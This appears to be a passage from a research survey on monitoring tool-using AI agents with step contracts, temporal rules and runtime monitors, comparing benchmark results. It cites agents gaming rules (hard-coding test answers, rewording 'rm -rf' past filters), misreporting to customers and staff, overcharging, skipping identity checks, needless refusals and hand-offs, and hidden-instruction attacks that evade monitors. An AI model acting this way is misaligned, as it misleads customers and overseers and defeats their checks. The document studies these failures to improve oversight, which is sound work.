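Tests of the final result can have the same fault if they are written for only one solution. For *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two researchers reviewed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. One found 37 valid runs that the benchmark had failed and the other found 35, with 34 in common. Some of these runs had solved the task in a way that the test didn't allow for, while others had given valid answers in an unexpected format. *Forethought* (2026) reports similar errors in the BFCL benchmark, including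 failed runs that had reached the right state by another valid path. The reviewers for *Forethought* may have helped build the system being tested, so their corrections are weaker evidence.

Another option is to have a language model judge each run. *CIPO* (2026) does this because exact matching can miss equivalent tools and other valid orders. But judges make mistakes too. In *MM-ToolSandbox* (2026), people passed 44 of 100 runs and a model judge passed 34, two of them wrongly, so it rejected 12 of the 44 valid runs. The paper on Meta's checking program tested it on 450 runs that people had labelled, alongside a language model that had the same criteria:

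| Checker | Share of valid runs rejected | Share of passed runs that were invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Checking program in *ARE* | 5% | 1% |
| Language model in *ARE* | 17% | 47% |
| Model judge in *MM-ToolSandbox* | 27% | 6% |

The two papers used different tasks, so the last row isn't directly comparable with the others. The 5% may also be too low, because the labels recorded the verdict the program was supposed to give, so a run that used an equivalent write tool may have counted as correctly rejected.

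*Prefix Executability* (2026) measures how far a run gets before an action fails to execute, so it doesn't need reference traces. It accepts any sequence of actions that executes, but it would miss the skipped check for whether flights had already been flown, because the airline's cancellation tool would still execute.

An overseer could review a run because it departed from the usual route, even if every condition in the contract was true. For each task, *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) identifies the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, and it links departures from that set to failure. The measure leaves out the order of the calls because including it added noise without making the measure more sensitive.

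## What per-step conditions leave out

A run can satisfy every step contract in the airline plan and still include something the overseer would object to. The contracts don't limit what else changes, they test each step mostly in isolation, and they can't check the meaning of a conversation.

### Side effects

The postcondition of the cancellation is that the airline's database lists reservation A as cancelled. If the agent also changes the email address on the customer's account, the postcondition is still true. The change doesn't violate the plan's invariant either, because the invariant covers only bookings and money.

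An author could add "the email address is unchanged" to the postcondition, then do the same for the phone number, the saved cards and so on, but the list would never end. AI researchers call the problem of specifying what an action leaves unchanged, without listing all of it, the *frame problem*. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995) discuss it in *On the frame problem in procedure specifications*. STRIPS treated everything outside an action's listed effects as unchanged, but a real tool can still change other things.

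The documentation of OpenJML, which checks Java programs against written contracts, gives the example of a method that should increase one counter and leave a second one unchanged. A postcondition can require the second counter to keep its old value. But nobody can write such a postcondition for every variable the caller can see, partly because the method can't see some of them. *Verification of Modifies Clauses in Dynamic Logic with Non-rigid Functions*, by Engel, Roth and colleagues, adds that this approach is impossible if the person writing the contract doesn't know the whole program. Someone writing contracts for an airline's agent usually doesn't.

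The usual remedy is a *frame condition*, which lists what a step may change and requires everything else to stay the same. JML, the contract language that OpenJML uses, has an "assignable" clause for this. Dafny has a "modifies" clause, which its manual lists alongside preconditions and postconditions. For the cancellation, the clause might allow changes to the status of reservation A, the seats it held and the airline's log. If the clause omitted the seats, the monitor would flag every cancellation.

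This kind of over-strictness occurs in ordinary programming too. In an example from Dafny's help pages, a program creates an array and then calls a method that fills it in. Dafny rejects the call because the method changes an array that the program has no stated permission to change, even though the program just created it.

Dafny checks frame conditions against the program's source code. An agent's monitor rarely has the source code of the tools the agent calls, so it has to compare the state before and after the agent acts. The AppWorld benchmark does this at the end of a task to catch "collateral damage". That is easier in a simulation, where nobody else is using the apps. In an airline's live booking system, staff and customers make changes all day, so the monitor would also need to know who made each one. The comparison would still miss effects outside the database, such as an email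 to the wrong person.

Some of the airline rules that He and colleagues wrote for SOTERIA are frame conditions on single facts. For example, an update to the passenger list must not change the number of passengers. Such rules are easy to check, but they protect only the facts that their writers thought of.

### Order, history and count

Sometimes each call is acceptable on its own but the sequence isn't. Xiao and colleagues give four examples, written in *temporal logic*, which adds words about time to ordinary logic. In the formulas below, G means "always from now on", U means "until", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or".

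| Rule | Formula | A run that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only after a policy check | (¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund | refund, check |
| Don't modify a file after its money-laundering check | G(check → G ¬modify) | check, modify |
| Make at most two transfers | G(number of transfers ≤ 2) | transfer, transfer, transfer |
| After reading untrusted text, reconfirm before sending | (¬send U reconfirm) ∨ G ¬send | read, send |

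ContrAgent was tested on four runs, each of which breaks a different rule using only calls that also occur in a permitted run. It caught all four violations, while a monitor that looks at one call at a time missed them all. The runs were designed to have this result, so the test shows what the rules can express, not how often agents break them.

In their analysis of τ²-Bench, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of the telecom runs it completed successfully, though the policy required the lookup first. But breaking a rule about sequence isn't always serious. In 97% to 99% of its successful runs, Claude 3.7 broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which probably did little harm.

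Temporal formulas are easy to get wrong. The last formula in the table never mentions reading untrusted text. It therefore requires a confirmation before the first send even if the agent has read nothing suspicious, and it accepts one that came *before* the agent read the text. A formula that matches the rule would be:

G(read → ((¬send U reconfirm) ∨ G ¬send))

The refund formula doesn't refer to a customer, so a policy check for one customer would permit refunds to all the others. ContrAgent can compare the arguments of a call with stored values, but whoever writes the formula has to include the comparison.

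### Turning a temporal rule into an automaton

A monitor can't wait until the run is over to evaluate a formula. ContrAgent therefore treats each one as a *finite automaton*, a machine that has a fixed set of states and moves between them as events arrive. For "refund only after a policy check", it needs three:

| Current state | After a policy check | After a refund | After any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
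| Unchecked | Checked | Violated | Unchecked |
| Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The automaton starts in Unchecked. If the agent looks up the order, checks the policy and pays the refund, the automaton moves to Checked and stays there. If the agent proposes the refund straight after the lookup, the next state would be Violated, so the monitor blocks the call and leaves the automaton in Unchecked. The agent can then check the policy and try again. A run that ends in Unchecked is also fine, because it contains no refund.

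The limit on transfers could work the same way, with one state for each number of transfers. A limit of 1,000 would then need 1,002 states, including one for zero and one for a violation. ContrAgent instead keeps the count outside the automaton and passes in only whether the limit still holds, so two states are enough.

After each event, ContrAgent rewrites the formula as the condition the rest of the run must satisfy, instead of building the whole automaton in advance. Once a file has had its money-laundering check, for example, the remaining formula includes G ¬modify. If it simplifies to "false", the monitor reports a violation.

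Waiting for the remaining formula to simplify to "false" can mean detecting a violation later than necessary. Suppose a contract requires a confirmation email after every refund and forbids emails to customers who have opted out. If the agent refunds a customer who has opted out, nothing it does afterwards can satisfy both requirements. But the formula may not simplify to "false" until the agent sends the email or the run ends.

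An automaton also has to recognise the events it is meant to track. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider gives the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file, and points out that whoever writes the rule has to identify every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. An agent that can run terminal commands can send an email without calling the email tool, and a rule that names only the email tool would miss it.

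### Obligations to act later

Some rules require an action after the step they concern. One rule from He and colleagues, for agents that handle files, requires every write to be followed later by a read of the same file, so that the agent can check the result. In one run without SOTERIA, Gemini 3 Flash had to report the best result from a set of experiments. It listed the experiments, wrote its answer to a file and stopped without reading the file back.

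A plan may require that every written file is eventually read. No precondition on the write can guarantee the later read. The requirement is a liveness property, so no finite part of the run can disprove it. Schneider proved that a monitor limited to watching a program's steps and halting it can enforce only safety properties.

A monitor cannot predict what the program will do next. If the run so far would be unacceptable as a complete run, the monitor has to stop the program before it gets that far, because the program might end there. For example, a rule may require the agent to read a file after writing to it. Immediately after a write, the file is still unread, so a monitor enforcing the rule strictly would have to block every write, including those that the agent was about to check.

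Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can block every action other than providing the service, but it can't make the seller act.

Halting the agent can't enforce every safety property either. "No customer waits more than an hour for a refund" is a safety property, because it fails at a definite moment, but the customer keeps waiting after the agent is halted. The monitor can therefore detect a missed deadline, as with the approval agent described earlier, but can't prevent it. It could enforce a limit of ten steps, because a halted agent takes no more steps.

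One of several ways around this limit is SOTERIA's check of the plan, which passes only if every path to a successful end includes the required read. On 43 tasks involving files, documents and terminal commands, Gemini 3 Flash made 281 writes and 685 reads without SOTERIA, and 62 writes and 658 reads with it. The model also completed slightly more tasks with SOTERIA.

ContrAgent, which has no plan to check, reminds the agent of outstanding obligations at the end of the session. An overseer could go further and have the monitor reject the agent's final report until the agent has read the file. "Don't report completion before reading the file" is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it, but the file would still go unread if the agent crashed.

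An author can also require the follow-up to be the agent's next action, in which case ContrAgent rejects anything else. This is easier to enforce than requiring the follow-up "eventually", but it rules out some harmless sequences of actions. For example, an agent with two files to write would have to read the first one back before writing the second.

A more powerful monitor can delay or add actions as well as block them. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that let a program continue as if its actions had run, but hold those actions back until the whole sequence is acceptable. Such a monitor can enforce the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. It holds back every action until the program requests the audit, then releases them all. For the read-back rule, a monitor could keep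 new files in a temporary folder and move them to their real location only after the agent has read them.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method works for rules under which an endless run is valid exactly when it keeps reaching points where everything so far is acceptable. These include every safety property and some liveness properties. The method can fail for other rules, such as one requiring a program to eventually close every file it opens. If the program always opens the next file before closing the last one, an endless run satisfies the rule, but at least one file is always open, so the monitor would hold back the program's actions indefinitely.

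Many of an agent's actions can't wait in this way. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and needs the reply before it can continue. The monitor can't pretend to have sent the email, because no reply would come. Refunds are similar if the agent has to tell the customer how the bank responded. For these actions, the overseer mostly has to rely on checking the plan beforehand and looking for unmet obligations afterwards.

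### Rules that depend on meaning

In the online shop that He and colleagues tested, a customer may cancel an order only if it is "no longer needed" or was "ordered by mistake". Their rule tests only whether the agent entered one of those two phrases. Suppose a customer wants to cancel because another shop is cheaper, and the agent enters "no longer needed". The entry passes the rule, but deciding whether it is accurate requires someone to read the conversation and interpret the policy.

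Formal rules sometimes omit the reason for an action. One of the airline plans that He and colleagues print lets insured customers cancel for reasons of health or weather. The corresponding formal rule requires only that the customer has insurance, so it would also allow an insured customer to cancel after a change of mind. Adding the reason to the rule would help only if the agent recorded it honestly.

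ContrAgent can search messages for particular words, but matching words is a crude test of meaning. A search for "guaranteed refund" would match both a false promise and the sentence "I can't offer a guaranteed refund."

Xiao and colleagues found the same limit with AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in emails and other text that the agent reads. Their contracts block a tool call that changes something if its target, such as a bank account, came from that text and served no purpose for the user or the task. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some of these only distracted the agent or changed what it told the user. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call using legitimate values. A monitor that examines values can't detect that the agent sent a real document to a real colleague because an attacker asked it to.

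The contracts also match values more or less literally. If an attacker spells out an account number in words and the agent converts it to digits, the monitor may fail to trace the number to its source.

Xiao and colleagues propose checking content separately. A person or another language model can do this, though earlier sections described how often model judges are wrong. An overseer can also leave fewer judgements to the agent. If the customer selects a reason for cancelling from a form, the monitor can compare the agent's entry with that selection and catch any misreporting by the agent, though the customer may still lie about the reason.

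In SOTERIA, a plan can leave a judgement to the model and put conditions on the answer. In one example, the model chooses flights for a customer, and the condition requires at least one flight and enough seats on each. That prevents some mistakes, but the model still decides which flights suit the customer.

### Satisfying the letter of a condition

An agent can make a condition true without doing the work that the condition stands for. The run described earlier, in which an agent upgraded a booking so that it would qualify for cancellation, is one example. Several of He and colleagues' other rules, as printed, leave similar room:

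| Rule | How an agent could satisfy it without serving its purpose |
|---|---|
| Read a file back after writing it | Read it, then ignore the errors |
| Look up product details before exchanging an item | Look up a different product |
| Include a WHERE clause, which selects the affected rows, when deleting from a database | Write a clause that selects every row |
| Don't use a terminal command containing "rm -rf" or three similar strings | Write "rm -r -f", which does the same thing |

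An agent can do this without intending to cheat. For example, it may read back a file, as the first rule requires, and overlook a wrong total.

Tests based on wording can also block harmless actions. Another rule forbids terminal commands that contain both "rm" (the command for deleting files) and an important file extension such as ".csv". As printed, it would block "python transform.py sales.csv", because "transform" contains the letters "rm".

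Coding agents are especially exposed to this problem because the tests they have to pass are postconditions. Suppose a test checks that a program charges €12.50 in tax on one sample invoice. The agent could fix the calculation, hard-code 12.50 for that invoice, or edit the test. A frame condition that forbids changes to the test files rules out editing the test but not hard-coding the answer. Tests that the agent hasn't seen would probably expose the hard-coded answer, unless the agent guessed what was in them.

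An agent can keep every rule without gaming any of them and still fail to complete the task. On the same 43 file and terminal tasks, all four models that used SOTERIA kept every written rule but completed only 9% to 19% of the tasks. Most of those rules cover precautions, such as listing a folder before deleting from it, and place few requirements on the result.

Conditions are harder to satisfy without achieving their purpose if they test that purpose more directly. The read-back rule could require the figures in the file to match those in the source data. The exchange rule could require that the customer receive the product the agent looked up. It also helps to base conditions on facts that the agent can't alter, or to record those facts before it starts. Each of these changes takes more work, and the monitor needs something reliable to compare against.

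### Whether these rules still leave the agent free

Rules about order, history and count can technically remain conditions on single steps, so adding them doesn't have to turn step contracts back into a list of planned actions. The state already includes the task record, and the monitor can store the automaton's current state there. "Refund only after a policy check" then becomes a precondition that the automaton must be in the Checked state before the agent issues a refund. An obligation to act later can become a precondition of the agent's final report.

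The number of orders the agent may follow depends on how many such rules there are. With no rules, the five steps of the airline plan could occur in 120 orders. Requiring the cancellation to come before the refund leaves 60, and the plan's full set of preconditions leaves the two counted earlier. Also requiring the agent to check the flown status before computing the hours would protect nobody, but it would leave only the order that the action-sequence standard requires.

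Even then, a strict action sequence would forbid calls it doesn't list, whereas contracts with temporal rules like those above would allow them unless they broke a rule. Under the contracts, the agent could still repeat a lookup or read the flights back to the customer. A rule that dictates the agent's next action removes this freedom for that moment, so it is much closer to prescribing the sequence.

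Frame conditions forbid any change to the state that the author didn't list, but they don't apply to the calls themselves. The agent may carry out the cancellation in any way, as long as nothing else has changed afterwards. An overseer can therefore be strict about side effects without restricting how the agent works.

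## Violations caught and legitimate actions blocked in tests

A monitor can make two kinds of error. It can let a consequential departure through because no condition flags it (a *missed violation*), or it can refuse an action that was legitimate (a *wrongful block*). Each error has a rate:

- missed-violation rate = violations the monitor let through ÷ all violations
- wrongful-block rate = legitimate actions the monitor refused ÷ all legitimate actions

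Researchers often report *recall*, the share of violations that a monitor catches. A monitor with 75% recall misses 25% of violations. Recall and the share of legitimate actions blocked should be reported together, because a monitor can catch every violation by refusing every call, or avoid blocking any legitimate action by allowing every call.

Some studies count calls and others count whole runs, and the resulting rates can differ widely. If a monitor wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate calls, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 18% of faultless 20-call runs (1 − 0.99²⁰).

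### SOPBench

Measuring how many violations a check catches, or how many legitimate actions it blocks, requires knowing which actions were legitimate. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, now called SOPBench after "standard operating procedure", that uses a program to determine this. Agents serve the customers of a bank, a library, a driving-licence office and similar organisations, and each service has conditions. To book a driving test, for example, a customer must be at least 16 and have passed the knowledge test. The test cases vary which conditions are met, so the agent should carry out some requests and refuse others.

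The agent reads the rules in its instructions, while a separate program enforces the same rules in code. A run passes if it meets three requirements:

1. The agent took no action that the program would have refused.
2. The final database matches the program's.
3. Every required check came before the action that depends on it.

The third requirement is there because an agent can guess correctly. The run in the airline example that skipped a check would fail this requirement. It also allows some variation. If the rules accept either a password or a social security number as identification, the agent can check either one.

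### ContrAgent during live runs

Xiao and colleagues tested their contract monitor, ContrAgent, on 40 tasks from each of SOPBench's seven current domains, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. They ran each setup three times. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs and so have a commercial interest in the outcome.

| Arrangement | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly stopped |
|---|---|---|
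| No procedure and no monitor | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges every call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The judge stopped as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent did, but it also prevented the agent from completing most of the allowed ones.

The jump from 32% to 98% overstates ContrAgent's advantage, because the agent in the first row had never seen the procedure. The second row is a fairer comparison, since most deployed agents have been told their rules. Compared with the agent in that row, ContrAgent stopped a higher share of forbidden tasks, by 4 percentage points, and completed a higher share of allowed ones, by 26 points.

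The agent with the procedure in its instructions erred mostly by refusing allowed requests, and it did so more often as the number of rules grew. On tasks with ten or more rules, it completed 18% of the allowed requests, while the agent with ContrAgent completed all of them. On tasks with one or two rules, the agent with ContrAgent completed the fewest allowed requests, 78%, compared with 87% for the agent with the procedure in its instructions and 93% for the agent with no guard.

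Better wording might also have helped the agent that read the procedure. In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) rewrote SOPBench's rules as a kind of program text and tested six models. The models never did significantly worse with the new text than with the official prose, and they gained up to 16 points where they had done badly with the prose.

ContrAgent's remaining errors were in two domains. In healthcare, the agent sometimes didn't try again after receiving a message explaining why its action was blocked, although it was allowed to. In the university domain, the agent made a permitted change that the benchmark's scoring couldn't distinguish from the forbidden one.

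With a weaker agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, putting the procedure in the instructions stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%. Success on allowed tasks fell to 68% with ContrAgent. A monitor can block violations when an agent ignores its rules, but it doesn't make the agent better at allowed tasks.

These results don't show whether the agent followed the procedure on allowed tasks. Success on those tasks meant completing the customer's request, so the agent in the first row could score 91% without information about which checks it was supposed to run.

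### ContrAgent on recorded runs

Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded SOPBench runs by 23 models through the same contracts. Of the 5,435 runs that the benchmark labelled unsafe, ContrAgent caught about 75%. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe runs for 19 of the models, and the highest rate was 4.5%, for Llama 3.1 8B.

A monitor can miss a violation because it misjudges a fact that a contract mentions, or because no contract expresses the rule. The second is a failure of *coverage*, the share of important rules that the contracts express. To separate the two causes, the researchers corrected the monitor's answers on the test that most influenced its verdicts, which was whether the main action had succeeded. Recall rose from 75.1% to 75.4%. They conclude that the rest of the gap comes from coverage.

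That is probably right, since most of the facts involved can be read directly from the trace. But the experiment corrected only one test, so the case for coverage rests on elimination, and the missing rules remain unidentified. Depending on the model, 74% to 100% of the violations that ContrAgent caught concerned a value or a limit, which suggests that the contracts handle other kinds of rule less well.

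### Why the live and recorded results differ

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ContrAgent stopped 98% of forbidden tasks in live runs but caught only 54.7% of the 95 unsafe recorded runs. Xiao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The live figure of 98% is higher than the 54.7% recall partly because it covers all forbidden tasks, including the 32% that the agent got right without help, whereas recall covers only runs that contain a violation. But if ContrAgent had caught only 54.7% of the remaining live violations, the live figure would have been about 69% (32 + 0.547 × 68). To reach 98%, it had to stop about 97% of them.

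The violations were therefore probably different. The live agent didn't know the rules, so it often just did what the customer asked, which is easy for a contract to catch. SOPBench normally gives agents the rules, so the recorded violations were presumably the ones that remained after the model had read them and tried to comply. For example, a model might misapply a complicated rule that the people writing the contracts may also have found hard to express. The live test also used a sample of tasks, which may have been easier to monitor.

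When an agent already has its instructions, the recorded result is probably the better guide to how many of the remaining violations a monitor would catch. A live test of the monitor combined with the written procedure would settle the question, but Xiao and colleagues don't report one.

Recall also varied between models, from 54.7% to 81.0% among those with at least 50 unsafe runs. Several of the more capable models in this group, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, were in the lower half, but ContrAgent caught all 14 of GPT-5's unsafe runs.

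### Hidden instructions and unsafe records

Xiao and colleagues also tested ContrAgent on AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions described earlier. Across recorded runs by 22 models, it cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a wrongful-block rate of 0.8%. With GPT-4o, under the benchmark's main attack, the share fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed one fewer ordinary task. A trained classifier lowered the share to 8.0%, but it also reduced the ordinary tasks completed from 72.6% to 41.9%.

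The low rate of wrongful blocks depends on information an airline wouldn't have. ContrAgent's list of legitimate targets, such as the accounts the agent may pay, came partly from the benchmark's answer key. In ordinary use, someone would have to write that list before knowing what customers will ask for. Xiao and colleagues also report an attack rate of 0.8% for contracts learned from recorded attacks, but they scored those contracts on the same attacks, so this figure is weak evidence of how the contracts would perform against new ones.

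R-Judge is a set of 571 records of agents' behaviour, 301 of which people labelled unsafe. ContrAgent caught 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe. This means it wrongly flagged about 8 of the 270 safe records, or 3%. According to Xiao and colleagues, the unsafe records it missed were unsafe because of what the text meant.

### SOTERIA

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA, which checks a plan before the run and monitors the calls during it, on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 online-shop tasks from τ²-Bench, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon involving files, documents and terminal commands. They used four models and compared SOTERIA with an unguarded agent and three other guards.

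SOTERIA had no violations with any model on any benchmark. No other arrangement had more than 93% of runs without a violation. But SOTERIA's monitor blocks any call that would break one of 98 written rules, and the researchers used the same 98 rules to count violations. A working monitor would record almost no violations on such a test, however good or bad the rules were. The result shows that the software enforces its rules, but the test can't detect harm that no rule covers. The researchers also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

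Task completion is more informative because the benchmarks judge it independently of those rules. This table compares the share of tasks completed by the unguarded agent with the share completed under SOTERIA:

| Model | Airline | Online shop | Files and terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48% → 60% | 27% → 35% | 12% → 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% → 62% | 38% → 46% | 14% → 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% → 70% | 39% → 56% | 16% → 9% |
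| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% → 88% | 54% → 90% | 30% → 19% |

SOTERIA helped every model on the customer service tasks. On the file and terminal tasks, both Claude models completed fewer tasks with it. Haiku went from 7 to 4 and Opus from 13 to 8.

He and colleagues still report an improvement on those tasks, with Opus rising from 5 successes to 8, because they count a run as a success only if it also breaks no rule. Opus finished five fewer tasks in exchange, which an overseer should welcome if the rules mostly stopped it from damaging files, but which brought little benefit if they mostly enforced precautions like listing a folder before writing to it. The paper doesn't classify the violations by seriousness, so we can't tell which was the case.

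By the SOTERIA paper's measure of success, SOTERIA beat every other setup by 5 to 44 points with all four models on all three benchmarks, with one run per task. When the airline tasks were run five times with GPT-5.4-mini, and SOTERIA had three attempts to correct a plan instead of eight, it averaged 50.8%. AgentSpec, a simpler monitor with no plan, averaged 48.0%, and the margins of error overlapped. The extra correction attempts may explain some of SOTERIA's larger lead in the main test.

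#### What the plan and the monitor each contributed

He and colleagues added SOTERIA's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: completed | GPT-5.4-mini: no violation | Gemini 3 Flash: completed | Gemini 3 Flash: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 54% | 74% | 58% | 54% |
| Plan checked in advance | 56% | 80% | 56% | 56% |
| Ready-made sub-plans added | 54% | 80% | 62% | 58% |
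| Monitor added | 60% | 100% | 62% | 100% |

Checking the plan did little to stop violations because the agent could still depart from it. Even with a checked plan and sub-plans, 42% of Gemini's runs broke a rule. The monitor eliminated those violations without reducing task completion for either model.

On the online-shop tasks, much of SOTERIA's benefit for Opus came from making it less cautious. Without SOTERIA, Opus handed 23 tasks to a human and made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. In one case, it made 11 tool calls to gather everything it needed for an exchange, then transferred the customer to a human. It completed the exchange when SOTERIA's plan specified which change to make, whereas a monitor that only refuses calls couldn't have helped.

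SOTERIA cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as the unguarded agent per customer-service task, because it makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On file and terminal tasks, which need only one plan, it was cheaper than the unguarded agent with every model.

NeMo Guardrails, one of the guards in the comparison, uses a language model to judge each call, much like the judge in the SOPBench test, but it was far less obstructive. On the airline tasks, it changed completion by at most 6 points in either direction, though 18% to 40% of its runs still broke a rule. How often a judge blocks too much therefore depends heavily on the model, the instructions and the tasks, so the 24% success rate on SOPBench shouldn't be taken as typical.

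### Agent Behavioral Contracts and other monitors

He et al. also tested Bhardwaj's Agent Behavioral Contracts and found no violation in 52% to 93% of runs. Bhardwaj reports 88% to 100% compliance with hard rules for agents with a contract, and 84% to 100% for agents without one. The two sets of figures measure different things, so they are not directly comparable.

Bhardwaj's score is the average share of hard rules that an agent kept, so an agent can score well and still break a rule in most sessions. With a contract, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 94.6% of its hard rules but averaged 1.93 hard violations per session. He et al. count a run as clean only if it has no violations. If an agent has a 97.3% chance (Bhardwaj's average) of passing each of ten independent checks in a run, only about 76% of its runs will be clean.

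The two studies also used different tasks. Bhardwaj used one contract for a conversational financial adviser, with rules such as including a risk warning. The separate study by He and colleagues used tool calls and its own rules. That team also set up Bhardwaj's framework, Agent Behavioral Contracts, themselves, so it may not have performed at its best. In their tests, the framework raised the share of clean runs in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in the other three. On airline tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, the share fell from 58% to 52%. The framework may therefore help somewhat, but neither study shows that it reliably prevents violations.

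An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, such as blocking the call. When He and colleagues translated their own rules into AgentSpec's format, between 47% and 93% of its runs were clean. According to Xiao and colleagues, rules about the whole history of a run are harder to express in AgentSpec because its conditions concern the current situation.

Two other systems intervene earlier. Agent-C uses a theorem prover to check rules about the order of actions while the model is still generating its call. This requires word-by-word control over the model's output, which companies that rent a model often lack. VeriGuard has a language model write a policy as program code, proves properties of the code before use, and then monitors the agent with it. Neither He and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues ran these two systems, so there is no direct comparison of the systems' error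 rates with those above.

### Right results reached improperly

Several studies have tried to count the runs in the τ-bench family of tests that got full marks despite breaking a rule, as in the airline example, where the agent skipped a check. The counts are high but depend heavily on which rules the researchers include.

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (*Willful Disobedience*, 2026) built AgentPex, a tool that uses GPT-5 mini to extract rules from an agent's instructions and judge recorded runs against them. They applied it to 424 τ²-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Of the 58 runs in which Claude got full marks, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule.

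Most violations were of the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude broke it 449 times, out of 723 violations. GPT-4.1 broke it 29 times, and o4-mini never did.

Some of the others seem just as minor. In one run, a customer suspected that she had booked several flights for the same day, and Claude correctly cancelled two of her reservations. AgentPex marked Claude down for remarking that her itinerary now made more sense, because the policy forbids subjective comments. It also flagged Claude for not looking up the reservations again afterwards. A second lookup would have been a sensible precaution, but it came from a plan that GPT-5 mini had predicted and no overseer had approved.

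Human reviewers checked 13 of the violations AgentPex flagged and agreed with all of them. The high count therefore seems to come more from the choice of rules than from mistakes by the judge, although 13 is a small sample.

Xiao and colleagues replayed 4,464 τ²-Bench runs, with four attempts at each task, using contracts for 37 policy rules. This is what they found for Claude 3.7:

| Share of tasks in which all four attempts… | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
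|---|---|---|---|
| reached the right result | 60% | 36% | 25% |
| reached it and broke no rule | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| reached it and broke no rule, ignoring the one about messages and tool calls | 59% | 26% | 19% |

In retail, almost all the apparent misconduct came from breaking the message rule. In the other two domains, other violations still ruled out 6 to 10 points of the tasks. For GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which rarely broke the message rule, counting violations lowered the share by 4 to 14 points. The zeros therefore reflect one formatting habit more than how often Claude 3.7 reached results dishonestly or by luck.

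But the contracts may also understate the problem, because their 37 rules are only those that a program can check from the names, arguments and order of the calls. They omit rules that depend on facts in the airline's database, including some of the most important, such as the rules on whether a customer is entitled to compensation.

#### Separating consequential violations from the rest

The skipped check in the airline example mattered because the same behaviour could have done harm on another booking, and an overseer can judge other violations in the same way. By that test, writing a message alongside a tool call is usually harmless. Here are four violations from runs in the same family of benchmarks:

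| Violation | How often | What it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to the customer while calling a tool | 449 times in 140 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Usually nothing |
| Doing arithmetic without the required calculator | 11 times in the same runs | A wrong total |
| Changing an account without confirming who the customer is | 7 times in 140 runs by o4-mini | A change to a stranger's account |
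| Charging $209 after the customer agreed to $69 | One case, by Mistral-Large-3 | The customer had already overpaid |

The first three come from Sharma and colleagues, and the last from Cao and colleagues. The most frequent violation is the least serious, so simply counting violations can rank agents badly. Of the three models, o4-mini got the best AgentPex score for following the required workflow, although it was the only one that skipped identity checks.

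Sharma and colleagues warn that developers will start to ignore alerts if minor violations appear alongside serious ones, and they suggest grading violations by severity. With step contracts, an overseer could block calls that break an important rule and only record those that break minor rules. This would also reduce the harm from wrongful blocks, because a badly written minor rule could no longer stop the agent.

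Some of the most harmful violations that Cao and colleagues describe are misstatements, which contracts on tool calls would probably miss. In one run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked her up, found that she was a regular member, then transferred her to a human with a note calling her a Gold member. The run got full marks on the benchmark because the database hadn't changed, but the human could easily have paid her compensation she wasn't owed. In another run, Kimi-K2-Thinking made the right change to a booking but told the customer that a flight leaving at 11 pm would leave at 5 pm.

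The overcharge would have been easier to catch. A contract could require the charge to equal the amount the customer confirmed, provided the agent's software records that amount as a number.

#### A legitimate route that the final-state test would fail

In a case from Cao and colleagues, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket, which the airline's rules didn't allow. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel it, change its date or add insurance. It then offered her a separate booking for $186, which the rules permitted, and she accepted.

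The simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking, and the run got full marks. If the agent had made the booking, the run would have scored zero, because the answer key listed an unchanged database as the correct result. Cao and colleagues found a second, similar case. Step contracts would have accepted the new booking if it followed the booking rules.

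In that run, GPT-5 tried to transfer the customer to a human even though she had said that she didn't want a transfer under any circumstances. The final-state test couldn't detect this attempt either.

### What may change with stronger models

The newest models He and colleagues tested are Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and most models in the other studies are older. None of them was among the strongest available by late 2026, so the rates above may not apply to stronger models.

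Stronger models seem to carry out fewer forbidden actions. In the recorded SOPBench runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 417 unsafe runs and GPT-5 had 14. As violations become rarer, wrongful blocks make up a larger share of what a monitor does. Suppose a monitor catches 75% of violations and wrongly stops 1% of legitimate runs:

| Runs with a violation, out of 1,000 | Violations caught | Legitimate runs stopped |
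|---|---|---|
| 300 | 225 | 7 |
| 10 | 7 or 8 | About 10 |

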